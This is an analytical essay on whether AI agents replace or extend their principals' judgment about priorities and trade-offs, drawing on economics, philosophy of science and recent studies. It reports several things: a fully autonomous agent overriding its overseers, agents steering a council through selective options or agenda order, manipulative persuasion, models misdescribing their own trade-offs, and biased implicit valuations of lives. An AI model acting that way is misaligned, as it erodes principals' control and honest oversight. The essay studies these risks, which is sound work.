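# Whether AI agents should replace or extend human judgment about priorities and trade-offs

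## Priorities, trade-offs and delegation to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions on someone's behalf. Given the same request, a chatbot only replies, while an agent may also search the web, edit files, send messages and pay for things. The person or organization an agent acts for, such as a user, a firm or a government, is its principal.

Most multi-step tasks involve choices that the principal never spelled out. Someone who asks an agent to book a trip wants a low fare and a short journey, but the lowest fare often comes with the longest journey. Low cost and short travel time are objectives, things the principal wants the agent to achieve. A trade-off decision is a choice in which gaining on one objective means losing on another. A priority decision is a trade-off decision about what gets scarce time, money or attention first. An agent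 with forty software bugs to fix makes a priority decision each time it picks the next one.

These choices matter more as agents do more between instructions. Some of the best data come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, from October 2025 to April 2026, in which people worked with an agent that writes and runs software. One instruction set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes over a hundred. A classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and the agent made the other 30%, along with about 80% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). These shares are rough because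 they depend on a model's interpretation of the transcripts. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, where the agent's share is presumably larger. Use has grown since. By August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*.

### One budget, three projects

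In a hypothetical trade-off decision, a city has money for one construction project and asks an agent to choose among a bridge repair, a bus depot and a car park. The agent scores each project from 0 to 100 on two objectives, safety and service to residents.

| Project | Safety | Service | Total if safety counts for 0.5 | Total if safety counts for 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 80 | 40 | 60 | 64 |
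| Bus depot | 50 | 75 | 62.5 | 60 |
| Car park | 45 | 35 | 40 | 41 |

The bridge and the depot both beat the car park on safety and service, so a city that cares only about those two objectives has no reason to build the car park. Economists call such an option dominated. The undominated options, here the bridge and the depot, make up the Pareto frontier, and moving along it improves one objective only by worsening another. Moving from the depot to the bridge gains 30 points of safety and loses 35 points of service.

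Software that pursues several objectives can deal with this in two basic ways, which Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, sets side by side. It can stop at the frontier and present the undominated options. Or it can collapse the objectives into one number and pick the option with the highest total, which is called scalarisation. The usual number is a weighted sum, in which the weights say how much each objective counts against the others. If safety has weight w and service has the remainder, 1 − w, the totals are:

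- bridge: 80w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 40w
- depot: 50w + 75(1 − w) = 75 − 25w

The depot scores higher at w = 0.5, by 62.5 to 60, but the bridge scores higher at w = 0.6, by 64 to 60. The ranking changes at w = 35/65, or about 0.54, where the two totals are equal.

A weight in such a sum sets an exchange rate. At w = 0.6, one point of safety is worth one and a half points of service, and at w = 0.5 it is worth one. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for statisticians who merge many measures into one index, warns that people usually think of weights as degrees of importance, when in a weighted sum they are trade-offs. A councillor who tells the agent that safety matters more than service has ruled out any w of 0.5 or less but has not settled the choice, because 0.52 and 0.6 both fit the instruction and lead to different projects.

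New facts about the projects can move the flip point or make the weight irrelevant, but they can't supply the weight itself, which sets how many points of service a point of safety is worth. Suppose a new survey raises the bridge's safety score from 80 to 90. The flip point falls to about 0.47, so a city with w = 0.5 should now repair the bridge. If the survey also doubled the bridge's service score, the bridge would beat the depot on both counts and the weight would no longer matter.

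The OECD considers weights "essentially value judgements" whichever method produces them, and this would apply to w even if it were treated as a fact about the residents. The city could poll residents or give a panel of experts a budget of points to spread over the objectives, both methods the OECD describes. Someone would still have to decide whether residents or experts should set w, and whether people who cross the bridge every day should count for more than people who never do.

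An agent still makes a trade-off when nobody has told it which to make, and that trade-off is its default. If the council asks only for the best project overall and the agent averages the two scores, it has used w = 0.5 and the city gets a depot. The OECD similarly points out that giving every component of an index the same weight is still a way of weighting them.

The weight is only the most visible of several such choices. Another is how to scale the scores. Statisticians often stretch each set so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. Rescaling the three projects' scores this way moves the flip point from 0.54 to about 0.51, so a city with w = 0.52 would switch from the depot to the bridge because of a step that looks purely technical. Using a weighted sum is also a choice. Suppose a fourth project scores 60 on both objectives. It is undominated, but its total is 60 at every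 weight, and either the bridge or the depot always scores higher. A weighted sum would never select it, because a surplus on one objective makes up for any shortfall on the other. A council that required at least 55 points on each objective would choose it.

Real systems differ in where these choices fall. In driverless cars, as Wang describes standard practice, the planning software picks each trajectory by minimising one weighted sum that covers safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims that the result is a defensible ethical view of how to distribute risk. Wang contrasts this with work on liver transplants by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of allocation policies on US registry data. They recorded deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance for each policy,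 plotted the frontier, and left the choice among undominated policies to policymakers. Once policymakers adopt a policy, the software ranks patients automatically, so the human decision comes earlier and covers many cases at once. (Wang's main concern is with hard choices, in which neither option is better and the two are not equal either, a possibility that a single total excludes.)

### Prediction and judgment

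The city's scores and its weight are different kinds of input, which economists have a standard way of separating. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) defines prediction as using known information to generate new information. It defines judgment, in a deliberately narrow sense, as finding out what each outcome is worth.

Agrawal and colleagues' model starts from the textbook account of choice under uncertainty. A decision maker picks an action x and receives a payoff u(x, θ), where θ is the uncertain state of the world. A forecast narrows down θ, and the decision maker then picks the x with the highest expected payoff. The textbook account takes the payoff function u as given, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that someone has to work it out, which takes time and effort. Better prediction improves knowledge of θ but not of u.

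Their example is credit card fraud. A bank must approve or refuse a transaction without knowing for certain whether it is honest, so it has to compare two mistakes, refusing an honest customer and paying a thief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system estimates the chance of fraud at 15%. If paying a thief is nine times as bad as refusing an honest customer, the bank should refuse whenever the chance exceeds 10%, so it refuses this transaction. If paying a thief is only four times as bad, the threshold is 20%, so the bank approves the transaction on the same forecast.

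The same division appears in medicine. A system may report a one in three chance that a mass in a patient's liver is malignant. Whether to do a biopsy then depends on how bad an unnecessary biopsy would be compared with a missed cancer, which the scan does not show.

In Agrawal and colleagues' model, a perfect forecast has no value without judgment. The decision maker chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky action whose payoff might be higher or lower. Without further information, the safe action is the better choice. With a perfect forecast but no judgment, the decision maker knows which situation will arise but not whether the risky action would be better in it, and so still chooses the safe one. The forecast becomes valuable once someone can work out the payoffs. It then also saves effort, because nobody needs to think through situations that will not occur.

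A person need not be present at every decision. Agrawal and colleagues describe automation as judgment encoded in a machine. On their account, driverless cars are possible because people could specify in advance what a car should do in each situation, and the car uses prediction to identify the situation. They speculate that machines will handle common situations, where people already know the best action, and very obscure ones, where a fixed default is the best anyone can do. People would still judge the cases in between.

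Prediction and judgment are harder to separate in practice than in the model. A safety score of 80, for example, is partly a judgment, because whoever built the scale had to decide how many minor injuries count as much as one death. Agrawal and colleagues also assumed that an AI had no way, beyond rudimentary experiments, to infer what people value. Developers now routinely train AI systems on people's choices between answers, and an agent with access to twenty years of city budgets could make a decent guess at w. That guess is best understood as a prediction about the council, which can be accurate if the council has a settled view but has nothing to match if the council has never weighed safety against service.

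Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, found that better prediction raises the returns to some kinds of judgment and lowers the returns to others. They also found that people will delegate some decisions even when human input would have improved them. Their later model, in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), treats cognitive tools as substitutes for skill in carrying out a task. In this model, the tools always complement what the economists call opportunity judgment, the ability to notice that a process is worth starting or improving, but may or may not complement other kinds of judgment.

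### Delegation

Delegating a decision to an agent gives it the authority to settle the matter, while asking it for advice does not. The city's agent is giving advice if it sends the council a ranking and the council votes, but the city has delegated the decision if the agent may sign the construction contract itself. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) add in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation involves more than splitting a job into parts, because it also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who answers for the result. They classify tasks partly by how subjective success is. For highly subjective tasks, such as designing an attractive logo, they expect a person will typically have to specify the values and give feedback along the way.

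Economists studied delegation long before AI agents existed. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) describes their subject as the transfer of authority under unequal information and conflicting objectives. The city can easily face both problems. Its agent has read the engineering surveys, which most councillors have not. The agent may also pursue a slightly different objective from the council's, even if nobody has bad intentions. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) expresses this gap as D = U − W, where U is an outcome's value under the agent's objective and W is its value to the principal, here the council.

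Suppose the council's considered weight on safety is 0.6 and the agent uses 0.5. The bridge scores 60 with the agent's weight and 64 with the council's, so D is −4. The depot scores 62.5 with the agent's weight and 60 with the council's, so D is 2.5. The agent funds the depot, which leaves the council four points worse off than the bridge would have, although every forecast was correct.

The vocabulary leaves open who should choose the weight. In an interview, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025), Agrawal holds that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs. According to the episode notes for *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb agrees with critics who object to treating augmentation as good and automation as bad. One broad position is that people should keep the decisions about what matters more, and use agents to forecast, compare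 options and carry out what people decide. The other is that people should also hand over many of those decisions, because making them is a large part of the work they want agents to do.

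## What it means to replace or to extend someone's judgment

An agent replaces its principal's judgment when the outcome no longer depends on the principal's assessment of what matters. It extends that judgment when it widens what the principal can see, compare or do, and the outcome still depends on the principal's assessment. Many writers call this "augmenting" judgment. The test is whether the outcome would have differed if the principal had weighed the objectives differently.

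### Dependence on the principal's assessment

In the city's choice between the bridge and the bus depot, the bridge scores higher whenever safety has a weight above about 0.54. Suppose the council sets the weight at 0.6, and its agent works out the totals and signs the contract for the bridge. The council's judgment decided the outcome, even though the agent did the rest of the work, because the agent would have signed for the depot if the council had chosen 0.5. Now suppose the agent ignores the council's figure and always uses a built-in weight of 0.6. The city still gets the bridge, and the council may be just as happy with it, but the agent has replaced the council's judgment, because no change in the council's priorities would have led to the depot.

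Agreement is therefore poor evidence of dependence. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of an image classifier that correctly told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background, and so would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The paper argues that a system meets the standard of meaningful human control, which grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, only if it "tracks" human moral reasons, meaning that it would have acted differently had those reasons been different. It adapts the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false.

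Under the tracking condition, the reasons can belong to anyone in the chain, including designers, programmers and legislators. A driverless car could satisfy it by following the weights its engineers chose, even if the passenger's judgment had no effect on the ride. We therefore have to ask separately for each person whether the system replaces their judgment.

The counterfactual test needs to be more precise. A shift in weight from 0.6 to 0.65 would leave the bridge ahead even if the councillors did every calculation themselves, so the test has to cover every weight the council could plausibly have held, while keeping the facts fixed. The outcome must also change in the direction the council's priorities favour. An agent that built the car park whenever the council cared more about service would respond to those priorities but act against them. The outcome can be written as x = g(v, θ),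 where v is the principal's assessment and θ stands for the facts. The agent has replaced the principal's judgment if g yields the same x for every plausible v, even though different values of v favour different options. The last clause excludes cases where one option is better on every objective, since these involve no trade-off.

Dependence also comes in degrees. If an agent uses its own criteria to cut forty candidate projects to two before the council sees them, the council's weighting affects only the choice between those two. Researchers can sometimes estimate the counterfactual directly. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) presents a method for reconstructing how an agent's past run would have gone if the user had expressed a different intent.

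### Automation, advice and approval

Automating a task doesn't necessarily change who decides the trade-off. Transplant software can rank every patient automatically and still follow the balance that policymakers chose from the frontier. But a person who adopts a chatbot's recommendation without examining it has let the chatbot decide the trade-off, even though the chatbot carried out none of the task.

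*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) uses "AI delegation" for this kind of reliance, in which someone builds an AI system's recommendation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. Delegation normally means handing over authority, so "deferral" is a clearer word for going along with the agent's view, whether or not one notices. It remains uncertain how common deferral is because, as the paper acknowledges, most existing studies measure willingness, adoption or self-reported use rather than what people do when a decision has consequences.

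When a user approves what an agent has done, the agent may be extending the user's judgment or replacing it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) opens with a fictional user, Maya, whose agent has drafted a reply to her landlord, rebooked a cheaper flight to her sister's wedding, flagged a forgotten subscription and proposed a recipe. She approves all four with a tap. Her approval of the flight reflected her own judgment if she would have refused it had she cared more about arriving rested than about the fare. If she would have approved it anyway, perhaps because the screen showed only the saving, the agent settled the trade-off between price and comfort.

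### Scales for dividing the work

Researchers have several scales for describing how people and machines share a task. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided these tasks into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The scale for choosing an action has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides and acts while ignoring the human. About halfway up, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.

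Grading a system at each of the four stages describes it better than one overall grade, since a designer may automate the analysis heavily and leave the choice to a person. But weights can enter at any stage. An agent that only analyses the city's projects has already weighed safety against service if it reports one total for each project, while one that also chooses and acts may just be applying the council's weight of 0.6.

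*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent scale, which grades agents by how much of a program's flow the AI model controls.

| Level | What the model determines | What people still determine |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's flow | The whole flow |
| Router | When functions run | How functions work |
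| Tool call | How functions run | What functions run |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how | What functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, which it writes and runs | Nothing once it is running |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people rises as they give up more control. Language models make errors and behave inconsistently, and these faults compound when each step builds on the last without supervision. A fully autonomous system, which can write and run any code, could also override the people in charge of it. They conclude that developers should stop at partly autonomous systems. They also find that some benefits grow with autonomy, such as more help for less effort, so the case against full autonomy rests mainly on how severe the safety failures could be.

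Even if that argument succeeds, it concerns the risk of harm, and the levels are a poor guide to whose priorities decide the outcome. A router that determines which residents' complaints reach a councillor is making priority decisions at the second-lowest level. A fully autonomous agent might write its own code to find the undominated projects, then give the council the list to weigh. An agent's level is still loosely related to whose priorities decide, because a longer unsupervised run usually contains more choices that nobody specified.

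Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, classify tasks by how much the human is involved. Their Human Agency Scale runs from H1, where the agent handles a task alone, through H3, an equal partnership, to H5, where the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement. In early 2025 they surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations and had 52 AI experts rate the same 844 tasks. Workers wanted a higher level of human agency than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of the tasks, and the two groups chose the same level on 26.9%. In 47 of the occupations, H3 was the level workers wanted most often.

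The workers were asked how much collaboration with an AI system a task would need to be done effectively, which measures involvement. A clerk who spends all day answering an agent's queries while the agent decides who gets a loan is deeply involved but doesn't decide how to weigh the trade-offs. A traveller who tells an agent that an hour saved is worth $40 and leaves the rest to it is barely involved, but that figure shapes every booking. The experts' ratings also describe what AI could do in early 2025. Such ratings fall as models improve, but that is little evidence of whose priorities should govern the work.

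Wheeler and colleagues treat execution, collaboration, leadership and authority as separate parts of delegation. They surveyed 289 US adults about 45 uses of agents, from travel booking to emotional support. In open-ended answers, participants often wanted AI to do much of the work while people kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. However, having the final say does not guarantee control over the outcome.

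### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) model how someone can keep the right to decide but lose effective control over the decision. They call the right formal authority and the control real authority. Shareholders, for example, can have more formal than real authority, because their board may follow the executives, who in turn often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

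In the model, a principal and an agent can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look identical until someone investigates, and at least one would be a disaster, so nobody wants to pick at random. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. Both probabilities rise with effort, which is costly. The principal's favourite project pays her B. The agent's favourite pays her αB on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests coincide. If she keeps the right to decide, her expected payoff before the cost of her effort is

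EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The first term covers the cases in which she is informed and picks her own favourite. The second covers those in which only the agent is informed. She could refuse the agent's proposal, but αB is better than doing nothing, and choosing something else blindly might be disastrous. She therefore approves the proposal, which gives the agent real authority.

An invented example shows why she might stay uninformed. Suppose B is 100, e is 0.9 and α is 0.7. If she learns nothing she can expect 63, and if she learns everything she gets 100, so full information is worth 37. If a better agent raises e to 0.99 and α to 0.95, she can expect about 94 without learning anything, and full information is worth only 6. If the effort of informing herself is equivalent to losing 10, she should investigate the first agent's projects and approve the second's without checking. A more capable and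 better-aligned agent thus gives a sensible principal less reason to keep real authority. But the calculation assumes that she knows α, and a principal who has stopped checking may not notice when α falls.

Aghion and Tirole identify other conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including an overloaded superior, urgent decisions and oversight split among several superiors. A person who runs a dozen fast agents is likely to be overloaded and short of time.

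*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that advise organizations. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off. Its developer may also have limited how much its recommendations can change with context. Park tested an open-weight model before and after alignment training, in which a developer steers a model toward values such as safety and honesty. Across twenty business decisions with two options each, the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave legitimate reasons to. A firm could therefore state its priorities clearly and still get a recommendation that reflects the developer's priorities. The experiment tested only the model's recommendations, which managers remain free to ignore.

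### Two cases the counterfactual settles

Suppose a manager approves all two hundred of an agent's spending proposals in a quarter. The approval rate alone does not show whether the agent has replaced the manager's judgment. The manager might read each proposal and be ready to reject any that cut staff training to pay for travel, and the agent might never propose such a cut because it predicts this. The manager's priorities would then have shaped the proposals without a single rejection. A manager who would have approved those cuts too would have the same record, but that manager's priorities would have made no difference.

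*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) says an approver needs access to the relevant evidence and objections, the ability to ask for further checks, and real power to override. Without these, people may take the blame for outcomes they could not control. These conditions make judgment possible but don't show that it took place, because a manager who has all three can still approve everything without reading it.

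Software can extend a person's judgment by applying a rule they wrote once to a thousand decisions, even though nobody is present for any of them. Suppose a bank weighs the harm of approving a fraudulent card payment against the harm of refusing a legitimate one, and decides to refuse any payment with more than a 10% chance of fraud. Of its next thousand payments, sixty have a chance of fraud between 10% and 20%. If the bank had minded fraud less and set its threshold at 20%, the software would have approved those sixty and treated the other 940 the same way. The software extended the bank's judgment because that judgment decided every payment where the bank's weighing of the two mistakes could change the outcome.

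This holds as long as the rule is applied to the kinds of case the bank had in mind. If a customer stranded abroad needs to pay a hospital, refusing an honest payment is far worse than the bank assumed. The refusal still depends on the bank's general weighing of the trade-off, but nobody has weighed it for a case like this one.

A person can be responsible for a decision even when its outcome does not depend on their judgment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person remains answerable for the result, even though the coin would have landed the same way if their priorities had been different.

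### Three cases that need a second condition

An agent might predict perfectly what its owner would choose and act without asking. If the owner cared more about money and less about time, it would book a cheaper flight. Judged only by whether the outcome would change with the owner's values, the agent has not replaced the owner's judgment. That seems right for a preference the owner settled years ago, such as always taking an aisle seat, but wrong for a question the owner has never faced, such as whether to move an ageing parent into a care home. The owner has not thought that question through, even though the agent may correctly predict what they would conclude after a month of thought.

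Sometimes there may be no single conclusion to forecast. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) argues that reasons do not always favour one option, even after they are weighed against each other. An agent could then respond to every reason its owner has and still have to pick between options.

Honest persuasion raises a different difficulty. Suppose the city's chief engineer has the final say and initially gives safety a weight of 0.6, which favours the bridge. The agent points out that many night-shift workers cannot get to work without the depot. The engineer decides that she had undervalued service, lowers the weight on safety to 0.5 and funds the depot. Her final weight has to be the one that counts, or nobody could learn from advice without having their judgment replaced. But the outcome would depend on her final weight just as much if the agent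 had manipulated her into choosing 0.5.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which requires that the process behind a decision be the person's own. This ownership condition rules out manipulation such as brainwashing, subliminal persuasion and strong nudging. One can also ask whether a bad argument would have moved the engineer to 0.5 as easily. If so, she was deferring to the agent.

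True statements can also mislead if the agent leaves enough out. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, describes a prosecutor who charges an innocent person after a police officer withholds a video-supported alibi. The outcome depends on the prosecutor's assessment, since a more cautious prosecutor might not have brought the charge, but the officer's choice of evidence is the main explanation for the charge. Davidovic concludes that human judgment has to be part of the explanation of why an outcome happened, and that it is not enough for the outcome to have depended on a human decision. Even if the prosecutor's values were intact and only the facts were wrong, the prosecutor never weighed the case as it stood.

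Davidovic writes mainly about AI agents that combine and analyse battlefield data and help manage operations. The last case, a supervisor who oversees only the agents that oversee other agents, comes up when Davidovic asks whether people could still monitor such systems. A commander might tell an agent to maintain air superiority over a sector. The agent would break the order into smaller goals and reorder them whenever a new radar track appeared, making a stream of decisions about priorities. Davidovic argues that no person could follow these decisions in real time, so people would have to oversee the agent through other AI agents. The human at the top would then judge whether the overseeing agents were working as expected, but would not weigh the evidence about a target or the harm a strike would do.

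The supervisor could still switch everything off, and one who cared more about civilian lives might have done so before a particular strike. The strike therefore depends on the supervisor's values in a weak sense, even though the supervisor never considered it. If the supervisor sets a limit on expected civilian deaths and the overseeing agents enforce it, the supervisor has judged that one trade-off in advance, much as the bank did with its threshold, while the agents still settle the others. Davidovic leaves open whether such distant oversight could be enough. The argument is also partly about future systems, since Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, the battle-management platform used as the main example, runs on a language-model agent.

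The cases of the owner, the engineer and the supervisor show why dependence is not enough. The second condition is that the principal judged the trade-off in question. To meet it, the principal must have considered the gains and losses from each option, either in the case at hand or in the class of cases a rule covers, had enough of the relevant facts, and been able to change their mind for a good reason. The honestly persuaded engineer meets this condition, but the manipulated engineer, the prosecutor and a supervisor who only checks that the monitoring works do not. The perfectly predicted owner meets it for the aisle seat but not for the care home, where the agent's choice would match the owner's values but the owner would not have judged the trade-off.

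## Whether tasks can be delegated without delegating trade-offs

People are often advised to delegate work to an agent and keep the judgment for themselves. This works only if the agent can finish a task without settling any trade-off its principal would want to settle. Philosophers of science have debated a similar assumption since the 1950s, that scientists can do their work and leave the value judgments to the people who use the results.

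### Inductive risk

Richard Rudner's argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) implies that tasks can't be delegated without delegating trade-offs. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

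Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is, and whoever has to act can combine that probability with their own values. The economists' model of prediction and judgment divides the work in the same way. Jeffrey added that one hypothesis may bear on many decisions with very different stakes, so no single standard of proof could suit them all.

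Rudner had already considered this reply. To report a probability of 0.9, a scientist has to accept that the evidence supports 0.9 rather than 0.8. That is another hypothesis that might be wrong, so accepting it also requires a value judgment. Rudner's answer isn't decisive, because a defender of Jeffrey can say that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it.

Heather Douglas strengthened the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at what scientists do before they have a probability to report. Her main example was research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same set of rat liver slides on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and reached different tumour counts. Counting too many borderline slides as tumours leads to needless regulation, and counting too few leaves people exposed to a carcinogen. Pathologists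 make this trade-off each time they classify a borderline slide, before a regulator receives the probability.

A pathologist could report every doubtful slide to the regulator as doubtful. But researchers also choose which strain of rat to use and how to model the effect of low doses, and a regulator who reviewed all these choices would be redoing the research. So Douglas's argument allows Jeffrey's division for any one choice, but not for all of them at once.

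### From scientists to agents

Agents face the same problem. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that a principal cannot state in advance what she would prefer in every decision her agent will run into.

Suppose an agent is 95% sure that it has fixed a software bug. Another round of tests would take 20 minutes and catch any remaining fault. The tests are worth running if a failure would be worse than losing 400 minutes (20 minutes divided by 5%), or nearly seven hours. The agent should run them for a payroll system but probably not for a hobby website. An agent that reports the bug as fixed has made a trade-off between time and risk, even if nobody asked it to. It makes similar trade-offs when it decides how many suppliers to compare or how many sources to read before writing a summary.

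The agent could follow Jeffrey's advice and report the 95%. Researchers have built a working version of this. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, gave small language models 200 cases from fields such as medicine and finance, each with two possible actions and two possible mistakes. In one case, a university must decide whether to offer a struggling student academic support. If acting needlessly costs c₁ and failing to act when needed costs c₂, the model should act when the probability of the event is at least

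c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

If the university assigns a loss of 100 to needless support and 1,000 to a missed dropout, it should step in once a student's chance of dropping out reaches about 9%.

Before training, the models did badly even at this. They chose actions that contradicted their own stated probabilities, and those probabilities moved when the researchers changed only the costs. The second fault undermines Jeffrey's division, because the probability a principal receives then partly reflects the model's response to the stakes as well as the evidence. Training made the models much more consistent, including in fields they had not been trained on. The researchers also replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text, and trained models learned to report the probability, name any missing cost and decline to decide. For five of the six models, the best results came from a pair of specialists, one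 to check whether both costs were given and one to make the decision.

The experiment shows that software can do what Jeffrey asked of scientists once someone has reduced the problem to one event and two mistakes. Douglas's point applies to that reduction. The researchers chose which facts about the student to include and which two mistakes counted, but an agent working on an open-ended task usually has to make such choices itself. An agent also takes many steps for each instruction, and a principal who wanted a probability and a list of missing costs at every step would have little reason to use one.

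### Choosing what the principal sees

An agent can leave the final choice to its principal and still settle the trade-off by deciding which options to show. Suppose the city's project with 60 points on both safety and service is a cycle path. If the agent ranks the projects with a weight of 0.55 on safety and sends the council only the top two, the council sees the bridge (62) and the depot (61.25) but not the cycle path (60), even if it would have required at least 55 points on each objective.

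Order can matter as much as selection. Suppose the council does see all three projects, and that it has three equal blocs with these rankings:

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bridge | Depot | Cycle path |
| B | Depot | Cycle path | Bridge |
| C | Cycle path | Bridge | Depot |

In votes between two projects, the bridge beats the depot, the depot beats the cycle path and the cycle path beats the bridge, each time by two blocs to one. If the council votes on two projects and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. An agent that draws up the agenda can therefore get any of the three built, even though every councillor votes freely and sees every option.

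A single person with settled preferences has no such cycle, but many people stop at the first option that is good enough. A traveller who will take any flight under $400 and under eight hours gets whichever qualifying flight the agent lists first. Agents can be swayed in similar ways when they choose from lists. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve language models to choose between investments, and found that moving an option within the list could change how strongly a model favoured it, as could adding a third option that was plainly worse than one of the others. These shifts changed the model's choice only when it was close to indifferent, but the principal may strongly prefer one of two options that the model rates as nearly equal.

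### Measuring defaults

Medical triage gives some of the clearest evidence of which trade-offs an agent makes when nobody has specified them. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, sent only 48% of emergency cases to an emergency department and wrongly sent about 10% of the others there. One explanation is that the system could not recognise emergencies. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested another explanation, that the system could recognise emergencies but gave too much weight to avoiding needless visits.

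Researchers asked several models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care, and in a separate query asked what the patient should do. From the two sets of answers, they worked out how much worse a missed emergency would have to be than a needless visit to best explain each model's decisions. For example, a model that sends patients to hospital once the chance of an emergency reaches one in six treats a missed emergency as five times as bad as a needless visit.

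All the models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered the service, were good at telling which patients were more likely to need emergency care. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from nobody having stated the trade-off. That can't be the whole explanation, because the service missed more emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would predict at the same rate of false alarms. The researchers also could not reproduce the service itself, whose instructions OpenAI has not disclosed.

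Across a larger set of 1,248 cases, the models' defaults ranged from moderately to strongly cautious about missed emergencies, and changed with how much a model reasoned. A clinic that switched models, or reduced reasoning to save money, could change its triage policy without knowing it.

Stating the cost ratio helps some models more than others. GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratio closely when they reasoned first. Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, and the smallest models without reasoning barely adjusted. Older open-weight models do worse still. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and Barrett, 2026) tested four of them on diabetes cases, using three wordings of the costs. Only two of the twelve combinations of model and wording responded correctly to both kinds of error.

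Asking a model what trade-off it makes is not a good substitute for measuring that trade-off. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred costs from models' decisions in four diagnosis tasks and compared them with the costs the models reported. All the models they tested struggled to describe the costs that explained their own decisions.

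Defaults also differ between developers. In Buchanan and Foster's investment task, every model avoided risk, but some did so much more than others, so the portfolio chosen from the same menu depended on whose model was used. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have a risk attitude they had picked beforehand. A principal with the right resources could therefore replace a default, at least for a trade-off as well defined as risk against return.

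Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked at a much wider range of values. They generated over 300,000 requests that each set two legitimate values against each other, and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Another model then scored every answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value. In more than 220,000 cases at least two models disagreed significantly, and in over 70,000 most of the models diverged. Claude models more often put ethical responsibility first, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. These results show that the choice of developer can decide which value is favoured when two conflict, but not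 how often models would disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to force conflicts.

The most striking claims about defaults concern the value of human lives. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), had models choose repeatedly between outcomes that involved different numbers of people from different countries. For each country they fitted a curve of the form

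U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of people and U is how much the model favours the outcome. The number of people from one country that gives the same U as one person from another is the implicit exchange rate. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives came out equal to one Japanese life, although the model might deny any such preference if asked outright.

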